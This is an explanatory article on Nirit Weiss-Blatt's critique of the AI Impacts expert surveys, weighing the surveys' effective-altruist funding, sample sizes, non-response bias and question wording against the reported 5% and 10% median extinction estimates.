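# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's critique of the AI Impacts expert surveys

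## What are the AI Impacts surveys, and what does Weiss-Blatt say is wrong with them?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a series of questionnaires about the future of artificial intelligence that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends to people who have published at leading AI venues. Its most widely cited result is that the median respondent puts the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or to something about as bad, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Since 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued that this figure deserves little trust because of who paid for the surveys, who ran them and how few people's answers it is based on.

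Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who wrote *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, a book on the public backlash against social media and the big technology companies. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she described the alarm over AI as far more extreme than anything she had covered in the book. She writes AI Panic, which Reletter's directory entry *AI PANIC* lists as a newsletter on AI "hype and panic". She also contributes to the technology site Techdirt, where her most recent article, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), is about a documentary on AI.

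Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Grace is its lead researcher and has led every survey in the series. Three other names come up constantly in the dispute. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. The rationalist community, a network that grew around the web forum LessWrong, overlaps with effective altruism and has long worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It is a main backer of the surveys and recommended one grant of $345,000 for them.

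### How the surveys work

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking nearly the same questions each time to track changes in opinion. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a post on the survey's methods, Grace notes that the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

AI Impacts finds its experts by choosing a set of publication venues, collecting the names of everyone who published there in the previous year, and writing to all those whose email addresses it can find. In the summer of 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 people answered, a response rate of about 17%. In October 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It collected 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of these, 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question,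 according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The team had first tested the invitation on two random groups of 1,003 people each and offered payment to only one. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 survey results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. TIME's short profile, *Katja Grace*, called the survey the largest of its kind. In October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published a journal version under the same title that also covers the 2022 survey. They caution that the respondents are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting.

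AI Impacts has more questions than one person would be willing to answer, so it assigns most of them at random, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. It also gives different wordings of the same question to different random groups to check for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance.

Such effects can be very large. Much of the survey concerns timing, particularly that of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which sounds almost equivalent, but their combined forecast reached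 50% only in 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

The other questions range from when AI could fold laundry to how much society should prioritise AI safety research (70% in 2023 wanted more priority for it). One block lists eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years. Respondents worried most about false information such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

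### The questions about extinction

Two types of question mention extinction. The first is about long-run impact, and everyone received it in 2023. AI Impacts tells respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then asks how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be in the long run. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which run from an extremely good one, such as people flourishing far more than they do now, through a roughly neutral one to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome.

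The second type names extinction directly. There are three versions, and each respondent in 2023 got one of them. All three open with "What probability do you put on" and share the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the period:

- In the general version the cause is "future AI advances", with no time limit.
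- In the control version it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
- The third version, new in 2023, repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

The outcome in all three is broader than extinction, so a respondent who expects people to survive but permanently lose all say over their future could also give a high number.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
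|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact: median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Long-run impact: share of respondents giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction, general version: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction, control version: median | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction, 100-year version: median | new in 2023 | 5% |

A median is the middle answer, so a median of 10% means that at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. This is how a result from the control version could become the popular claim that half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. In 2023, the means were 16.2% for the general version, 19.4% for the control version and 14.4% for the 100-year version. On the long-run impact question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in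 2023, while the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

On the long-run impact question in 2023, 68% of the same respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% (unrelated to the 48% in the table) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The 2024 survey would show whether any of this has changed, but its results do not seem to be public as of December 2026, so the newest published figures in the series are more than three years old. Grace first said in July 2025 that the results were on their way, in a comment under a forum question by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and the AI Impacts FAQ of October 31, 2025 listed them as "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a Manifold prediction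 market on the next survey's median, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend its deadline to wait for them. In May the FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research from that spring, relies on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

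### Weiss-Blatt's objections

Weiss-Blatt made this case on April 21, 2023, in a social-media thread addressed to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Five days later, Techdirt published a fuller version, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* (2023). Both came before the 2023 survey and use numbers from the 2022 one. The article responded to *The AI Dilemma*, a filmed talk in which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, cited the extinction figure three times.

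The case contains three charges that are easy to run together: that the surveyors are not neutral, that the figures are wrong, and that other people misuse them. Partisans can run an accurate survey, and a newspaper can garble a sound one, so evidence for one charge does not settle the others. The thread makes four claims, which the article then fills in:

1. The funders are effective altruist. In the article Weiss-Blatt lists Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, as sources of AI Impacts' money.
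2. The authors belong to the movement. Weiss-Blatt compares AI Impacts' work on AI safety to research on vaccine safety by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the anti-vaccine activist, and sees "the same inherent bias" in both.
3. Very few people answered the extinction questions. In 2022 the general version had 149 answers and the control version 162, out of 738 respondents.
4. The media repeated the figure without asking where it came from. Weiss-Blatt called on The New York Times and Time to correct opinion pieces that had used it.

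The Techdirt article also criticizes the survey questions. Weiss-Blatt finds "disempowerment of the human species" too vague to mean much and points out that neither version in the 2022 survey had a time limit; a version with a 100-year limit came that October. She objects that authors from two machine-learning conferences, some of them students, cannot represent a field of hundreds of thousands of researchers, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the results. She also quotes a podcast interviewer who asked Grace whether anyone should take seriously answers that vary so much with the wording and with where respondents had studied. Grace replied that noisy data could still be "some good evidence" when averaged, to which Weiss-Blatt responded, "Not really."

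Her later writing treats the survey more as part of a larger campaign than as faulty research. Two AI Panic posts, "The AI Panic Campaign" parts 1 and 2, extend her complaint about the media. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises them as saying that AI safety groups test which messages work best on the public and on politicians, to bring a fringe idea about extermination into the mainstream. When the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) quoted Weiss-Blatt among other critics. She commented on the effective altruism movement rather than the survey's method, saying that a growing number of people were having second thoughts about the movement's hold over AI companies and AI rules, and that "backlash is coming".

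The claim about money has grown the most. In December 2023, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt put effective altruist spending on "AI existential risk" at half a billion dollars since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* described a top-down movement that depends on a few billionaires, mainly Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025), which reported the figure after David Sacks cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. These sums cover all work on AI risk, and the surveys account for a very small part of them.

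## Do the funding and the authors' ties show that the surveys are biased?

Weiss-Blatt is right that AI Impacts has ties to effective altruism. Effective altruist donors supplied most of its known funding, and its lead researcher does not deny belonging to the movement. These ties alone do not make the results wrong. No public evidence suggests that a funder influenced the surveys, although the authors' interests clearly shaped what they asked and, to a lesser extent, which results they put first.

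### The money and the people

AI Impacts lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and some private donors as supporters on its donations page. Earlier money came from the Center for Effective Altruism, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the company Fathom Computing, and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. An EA Forum tally covers grants up to July 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* lists a later grant that drew on money from Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. All three funders that Weiss-Blatt named in April 2023 are among these funders.

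| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $450,000 | AI Impacts, total to July 2022 |
| FTX's Future Fund | $250,000 | AI Impacts, total to July 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | over $180,000 | AI Impacts, total to July 2022 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | $75,000 | AI Impacts, total to July 2022 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $341,000 | AI Impacts, general support, late 2023 |
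| Open Philanthropy | $345,000 | the expert survey |

Only the last of these grants was specifically for the survey. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in March 2024, after the 2023 survey, so the grant may also have paid for part of the 2024 survey. In the 2025 journal paper, Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. They include no statement of competing interests beside the funding note, so readers who don't already know the two funders' priorities won't learn them there.

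AI Impacts also had a closer tie to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) than any grant would create. Around the time of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts told supporters on its donations page that its new work was "being done at" MIRI and that cheques should go there. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known advocate of halting AI development. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) quote his call to "shut down all the large training runs" in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. MIRI and AI Impacts also share their main institutional backers. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy first, with $15.9 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund third.

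Weiss-Blatt's thread described three of the journal paper's nine authors, Grace, Zach Stein-Perlman and Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, as part of the movement. Five of the nine, including Grace and Stein-Perlman, list AI Impacts as their affiliation, two are at the universities of Bonn and Oxford, and two, including Weinstein-Raun, are independent. People's beliefs can't easily be inferred from their affiliations, but Grace has not disputed Weiss-Blatt's general point. She told Scientific American that the criticism "that we are EAs" is "probably hard to head off". She added that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, that she does not know what all her colleagues believe, and that views at AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think".

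The paper's acknowledgments raise more concern. Grace and colleagues thank nearly fifty people for "help with this research", including Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. They also thank Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, whose organizations issued the two open letters of 2023 on AI risk, and the election forecaster Nate Silver, who belongs to none of these groups. Grace and colleagues do not say how any of these people helped, though they could have done so in a sentence. Testing a draft questionnaire would be harmless, but readers should know if a funder suggested or reworded questions.

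### The half-billion-dollar claim

Weiss-Blatt's larger figure covers the whole field. For her December 2023 Techdirt article, she drew on grants listed on effective altruist organizations' websites and in two public databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. After Open Philanthropy, the main donors were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out grants for nearer-term AI ethics concerns such as fairness, privacy and jobs, so these do not inflate the total.

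The later versions of the figure are less careful. In May 2024 Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, wrote that Open Philanthropy alone had spent "nearly half a billion" dollars. The total then passed $1 billion because Weiss-Blatt added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. She explained this in a post on X that is preserved in a collection of bookmarks, *Test Information Space*. The $665 million was a single gift of a joke cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network. Her total therefore combines money that one institute received with grants that others paid out. The institute also passes some of its money on as grants, including part of the $341,000 for AI Impacts.

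The claim has been part of political debate since David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took it up. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom". The claim matters little for the surveys, since the size of the field doesn't show how anyone worded a questionnaire.

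One reply did address Weiss-Blatt by name. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He also pointed out that even AI developers see a few percent chance of extinction. The first remark is correct, but the second doesn't help defend the surveys if, as seems likely, the few percent figure comes from surveys of this kind.

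### Pleasing the funders

The ties could bias the surveys in several ways, most crudely if the surveyors slanted their results to keep their funding. Evidence of that might be a condition in a grant agreement, a question rewritten after a funder's comment, or results that changed when the funding did. Nobody seems to have published any such evidence.

Grace responded to this suspicion in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, without naming Weiss-Blatt. She called it "a reasonable concern in general" but doubted that it applied here. She said that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little to gain by trying to please a funder. She also said that a lot of the money raised for the survey, about $100,000, goes to paying respondents so that more of them answer, which reduces bias. She argued that it would be odd to spend that much on reducing bias and then feel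 obliged to reintroduce it.

The payments count in the survey's favor. A team that wanted only worried people to reply would have little reason to make them, although, as Grace concedes, they would also suit a team that just wanted to look unbiased. Her point that funding is easy to find is weaker. The donations page said that AI Impacts was "not fully funded through 2023", though this was about the whole organization, and surveys may have been easier to fund than its other work. More importantly, the money is easy to find because a small group of donors share an interest in the subject. Open Philanthropy made the survey grant under its program on risks from advanced AI. Funders like this do not need to pressure researchers, because they can pick ones who already see the problem as they do. Grace's reply does not address that possibility.

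In 2019 a team led by Baobao Zhang put the long-run impact question to authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2% in Zhang's survey, while AI Impacts has consistently found 5%. Who runs the survey may therefore shift the median by a few percentage points. The comparison is not a clean test of this, because the surveys differ in other ways and Zhang had co-written the paper on AI Impacts' 2016 survey. A survey that asked the same questions but was run by a team with no links to AI safety would be much better evidence.

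### The choice of questions

Shared conviction is most likely to bias the surveys through the choice of questions, since people who worry about extinction will ask about it. Three AI researchers whom Scientific American interviewed in January 2024 made this objection best. Weiss-Blatt's remark in that article was about the movement, not the survey.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He liked some of them but thought many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some of these require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

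This is a fair objection to the long-run impact question, where the 5% applies only if such machines exist. It does not apply to the three extinction questions, which are not conditional on any assumption and had medians of at least 5%. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer. Respondents do not have to justify their numbers, and he doubts that most of them do a careful risk analysis first. Grace largely agrees. In the FAQ, she calls the forecasts rough estimates and says there is "little reason" to think them highly reliable.

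Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey invites "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI involved could do, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. Two versions of the extinction question slightly address the first objection, one by adding a time limit and the other by specifying a loss of control. But neither describes a sequence of events, so a respondent who answers 5% could be thinking of almost any scenario.

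Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected instead that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics, even after widening its list of venues in 2023. Both are small compared with the main machine-learning conferences, so including them would probably not have moved the medians much. But the omission is some evidence of whom the surveyors regarded as experts on what AI might do to society. Mitchell received an invitation herself and ignored it, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

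Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should "definitely" be "at least one survey" about it. This is a good defense of asking the question. In making it, Grace also accepts that the surveyors' interests determine what they ask about, which is true of most surveys and does no harm as long as the questions do not push people towards an answer.

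There is some evidence on whether the surveys are biased. In 2023, half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before anything mentioned extinction. The researchers also ran a small experiment on the question of how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Earlier surveys had given four examples of "safety research", and in 2023 half of the respondents saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The added example made no difference to the answers. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment tested a question about research priorities, not one about extinction. A more useful experiment would ask some people the extinction question on its own, with nothing about AI risk before or after it.

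### What the authors chose to emphasize

Outsiders can check for selective reporting by comparing the paper with the data, because Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers and the full set of questions online. In December 2024, Weinstein-Raun published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey on the AI Impacts blog and made the code public.

The paper includes several results that would not help a campaign about extinction. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% of respondents chose faster progress and 35% chose slower. Just over half thought that the possibility of an advanced AI doing exactly what people ask for, and not what they want, was a very important problem or one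 of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

None of this is in the abstract, and many readers read no further. The abstract says that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and that there was "broad agreement" on giving more priority to research on AI risks. It also mentions the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so it is not one-sided. Still, a team with the opposite worries would surely have included the 55%. Its omission is the clearest sign of the authors' outlook in their reporting, but a modest one, since the paper has a section on that figure.

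The paper also contains a small mistake that makes one result sound more alarming. In the body, the authors write that up to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but in the abstract they write "at least". Only "at least" can be right for the 51%, because the median answer to that version of the question was exactly 10%.

Peer review did not catch this. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* did not publish the paper until October 2025, so Weiss-Blatt was right when she complained in April 2023 that no journal had published the 2022 results. Grace answers that the same journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey, so reviewers had in effect approved the method. That is a reasonable defense of the method, but it does not cover the later analysis, which the press was using long before the journal published it.

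Reviewers can judge whether the conclusions follow from the survey answers, and anyone with the data can recalculate a median, but neither check can show how people would have answered a different question. The 2024 results are unpublished, so they do not yet have even these safeguards.

### The comparison with Kennedy

Weiss-Blatt's comparison with Robert F. Kennedy Jr. makes most sense as a point about disclosure. Anyone reading a vaccine safety study by a famous opponent of vaccines would want to know who wrote it. Similarly, people who hear what AI researchers think about extinction should know that the surveyors were already concerned about it. AI Impacts publishes the names of its funders, but that doesn't much help someone who sees the survey's figure in a newspaper.

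The comparison with Kennedy doesn't show that the results are wrong. When Kennedy writes about vaccine safety, he selects the evidence and draws the conclusion himself. The 5% is the median answer from people whom AI Impacts contacted because of where they had published, so Grace could not have chosen it. A closer parallel would be Kennedy writing to every recent author at the main immunology conferences, then publishing his questions and their answers. It would be wise to examine his wording and response rate with great suspicion. But if half of the immunologists who replied gave some vaccine at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, his reputation would not explain their answers. The cases also differ because decades of independent research contradict Kennedy on vaccines, while no comparable record exists for checking a forecast of human extinction.

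The rule about disclosure applies to critics too. Weiss-Blatt's co-authors on *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* work for the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, and the three argue that extreme rhetoric about AI could lead to rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". That is a good reason to check her claims about AI Impacts' funding, and she is right about the grants themselves.

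## Do the extinction figures represent what AI researchers think?

The surveys probably give a fair idea of how researchers who publish at the main AI conferences respond when asked for the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Weiss-Blatt's complaint that few people answered was reasonable in April 2023, but the larger survey that October produced the same medians. The harder problem is that about five in six of the people contacted never replied. If they are even moderately less worried than the respondents, the 5% median is too high, although a sizable minority of researchers would still see a serious risk.

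### How many people answered

In her thread, Weiss-Blatt compares the number of people who answered the extinction question in 2022 (149 for the general version and 162 for the control version) with the 738 who responded to the survey and the roughly 4,271 whom AI Impacts contacted. Under 4% of the people contacted answered the control version.

The comparison with the 738 is misleading, though, because most of the people who didn't answer each question never saw it. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), only "a subset of participants" got an extinction question, and each of them got just one version. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. At that rate, at most about 165 people saw the general version and 180 saw the control version, so roughly 400 of the 738 saw neither. Some had quit the survey by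 then, and the rest were never assigned an extinction question.

AI Impacts mostly assigned questions at random, though people who had taken part in two earlier surveys got their old questions again. The 162 are therefore close to a random sample of the respondents. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If half of the 162 gave at least a 10% chance, the margin would be about 8 percentage points, so the true share among all respondents would probably lie between 42% and 58%.

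That range is wide, but the result still has some value. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version, 661 the control version and 655 the 100-year version. The margin of error for the control version fell to about 4 points, and the medians for the two older versions did not change. The larger samples mostly resolve the complaint about small numbers. They can't show whether the respondents resemble the other people AI Impacts contacted, because people were randomly assigned to a version only after they had decided to take part.

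### People who started and did not finish

Skeptics might quit when they realize what the survey is about, leaving the worried to answer the questions at the end. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page. She adds that the medians would still be 5% in a worst case, where the 5% who quit were the least worried of all and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question.

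This answer is convincing for the 2023 survey. It is less convincing for the 2022 survey, which Weiss-Blatt originally criticized, because only 73% of participants finished it and 202 dropped out.

The long-run impact question, which 559 people answered, allows a similar worst-case calculation for 2022. About 268 of them (48%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the other 179 respondents would all have given it a lower chance, the share would be 268 out of 738, or 36%. That assumption is very pessimistic, since people abandon questionnaires for many reasons, but the calculation shows that drop-outs could have noticeably inflated the 2022 figures, though they could not account for them entirely.

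### People who never replied

Non-response bias arises when people who don't answer a survey hold different views from people who do. Collecting more answers does not correct it. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, but a slightly lower response rate.

Some arithmetic shows how much could be at stake. Take the 17% response rate from 2022 and the 48% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share among everyone contacted depends on what the silent 83% would have said:

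| Share giving at least 10% among people who did not reply | Share among everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| 48%, the same as respondents | 48% |
| 24%, half as likely | 28% |
| 0% | 8% |

The middle row is 0.17 × 48% + 0.83 × 24%. It would require worried researchers to be about 2.4 times as likely to reply as the others, which seems like a lot for a survey that did not advertise its interest in risk. The bottom row is unrealistic, but the response rate alone can't exclude it.

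A much smaller difference between the people who replied and those who did not would move the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the people who did not reply would have given it at least a 5% chance, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%.

Grace defends the 15% response rate in 2023 as normal. She cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defense of AI Impacts' competence, but it doesn't show that the respondents are typical, since a normal response rate leaves plenty of room for bias. Judging whether they are typical requires looking at why people replied.

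AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 emails as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most recipients could not have chosen to reply because of their views on extinction. But the emails named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. People could also read up to three pages of questions before having to answer any. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering, and Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. Grace thinks many of them left before the third page, the first to mention extinction.

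In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who did not want to take part to explain why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions: they did not want to encourage advocacy for slowing AI, or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve answers are far too few to estimate how common such reasons are, but they confirm that some skeptics stay away on purpose.

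The $50 payment for about 16 minutes' work gave researchers a reason to reply that had nothing to do with their opinions about AI, so it should have reduced any bias in who replied. But 85% still did not reply, so the payment can't have removed the problem.

In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. The logos all drew response rates of 8% or 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. Invitations naming Oxford alone did especially well, and those naming Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace says this was "not a careful scientific experiment", because she sent very small batches and changed other parts of the invitation as she went.

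The trial makes it unlikely that a familiar logo brought in many sympathizers. But a MIRI logo could attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics without changing the response rate. Grace reports how many people replied to each version, but not whether their answers differed.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. These gaps probably did not raise the extinction figures much. The median extinction estimate was 5% in both industry and academia, and highly cited authors answered the long-run impact question much like everyone else. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but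 made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often and gave a higher median, 10%, so their lower response rate would pull the overall figure down. These comparisons cannot rule out response bias, because people with the same job, country and citation count can still disagree about extinction.

**Prior interest.** The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer to the extinction questions, with all three versions combined, was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", but only about 10% of respondents chose "a great deal". AI safety enthusiasts therefore can't be the reason the overall median is as high as 5%. The comparison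 is much weaker evidence about missing skeptics, because a researcher who finds the subject silly and deletes the invitation is absent from every subgroup.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with a bias so large that it made a fringe opinion look like widespread concern. But a smaller bias could quite possibly have raised the median from 2% or 3% to 5%, and nothing AI Impacts has published rules that out. Grace accepts that more could be done, for example by paying a group of people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ.

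### What an answer of 5% means

Even with a perfect sample, the medians would tend to jump between round numbers, because respondents favor them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, pointed out that almost nobody answers 7%. In 2023, 47% of people who got the general version of the question gave at least a 10% chance, and the median was 5%. For the control version, the share was 51% and the median was 10%, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median. Mowshowitz puts the "real" median at around 8%.

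The control version should not have produced a higher number, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. When this happened in 2022, AI Impacts suggested it could be due to chance, since different people had answered each version, or to the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader category it belongs to. The 2023 gap is within the sampling error for a comparison of groups this size, about five points, so chance remains possible. But the control version got the higher median both times, so its 10% is best quoted alongside the other version's 5%.

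The wording also combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which Grace names as one of the survey's main limitations. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and she thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. She warns that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead people, particularly if the two outcomes bring different causes to mind. Grace therefore partly shares Weiss-Blatt's objection that the phrase is vague.

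The most dramatic evidence about wording comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues discuss. Karger's team asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on this scale. Some of them first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. A change that large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

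Grace doubts that AI researchers meant such tiny numbers. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them were confused and meant something minuscule. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that answers in the "1 in X" form may not be more reliable than ordinary ones. The lightning example could itself lower people's estimates.

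These are good reasons not to replace 5% with 1 in 20 million, but they don't show that AI researchers are immune to the effect, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys did not test for it. Giving a random group of respondents the "1 in X" version would take little extra work and would show whether 5% is a considered estimate or just a natural way of writing "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

### How other surveys compare

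The closest comparison is Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, which found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 (20%) took part. AI Impacts describes the survey's question as "similar but non-identical" to its own, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain it, because the survey team came from much the same circle as AI Impacts. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021), a companion paper, lists three of its six authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had earlier funded AI Impacts.

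Karger's team also surveyed specialists in 2022, asking how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer among AI experts was 3%, but there were so few of them that the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.5% to 10%. The median among 88 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, was 0.38%. The superforecasters' estimate is relevant to whether the risk is really as high as 5%, but much less relevant to whether AI researchers believe it is.

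In another 2022 survey, of computational linguistics researchers, 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target group took part. The question was worded differently from those in the AI Impacts surveys, but a large minority of respondents still took an extreme risk seriously.

Critics of the AI Impacts figures now more often cite a survey by a team at University College London, which asked researchers in summer 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The university and British public research funders paid for the work, so it is the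 most clearly independent of effective altruist money among the surveys discussed here.

The team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), Nature covered the findings in April 2026 in an article on whether warnings of AI doom are realistic. Intelligibberish's title is wrong, because the 3% are the people who named existential risk as their *greatest* worry. Karanam, a member of the team, makes a similar leap in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that "our survey suggests not".

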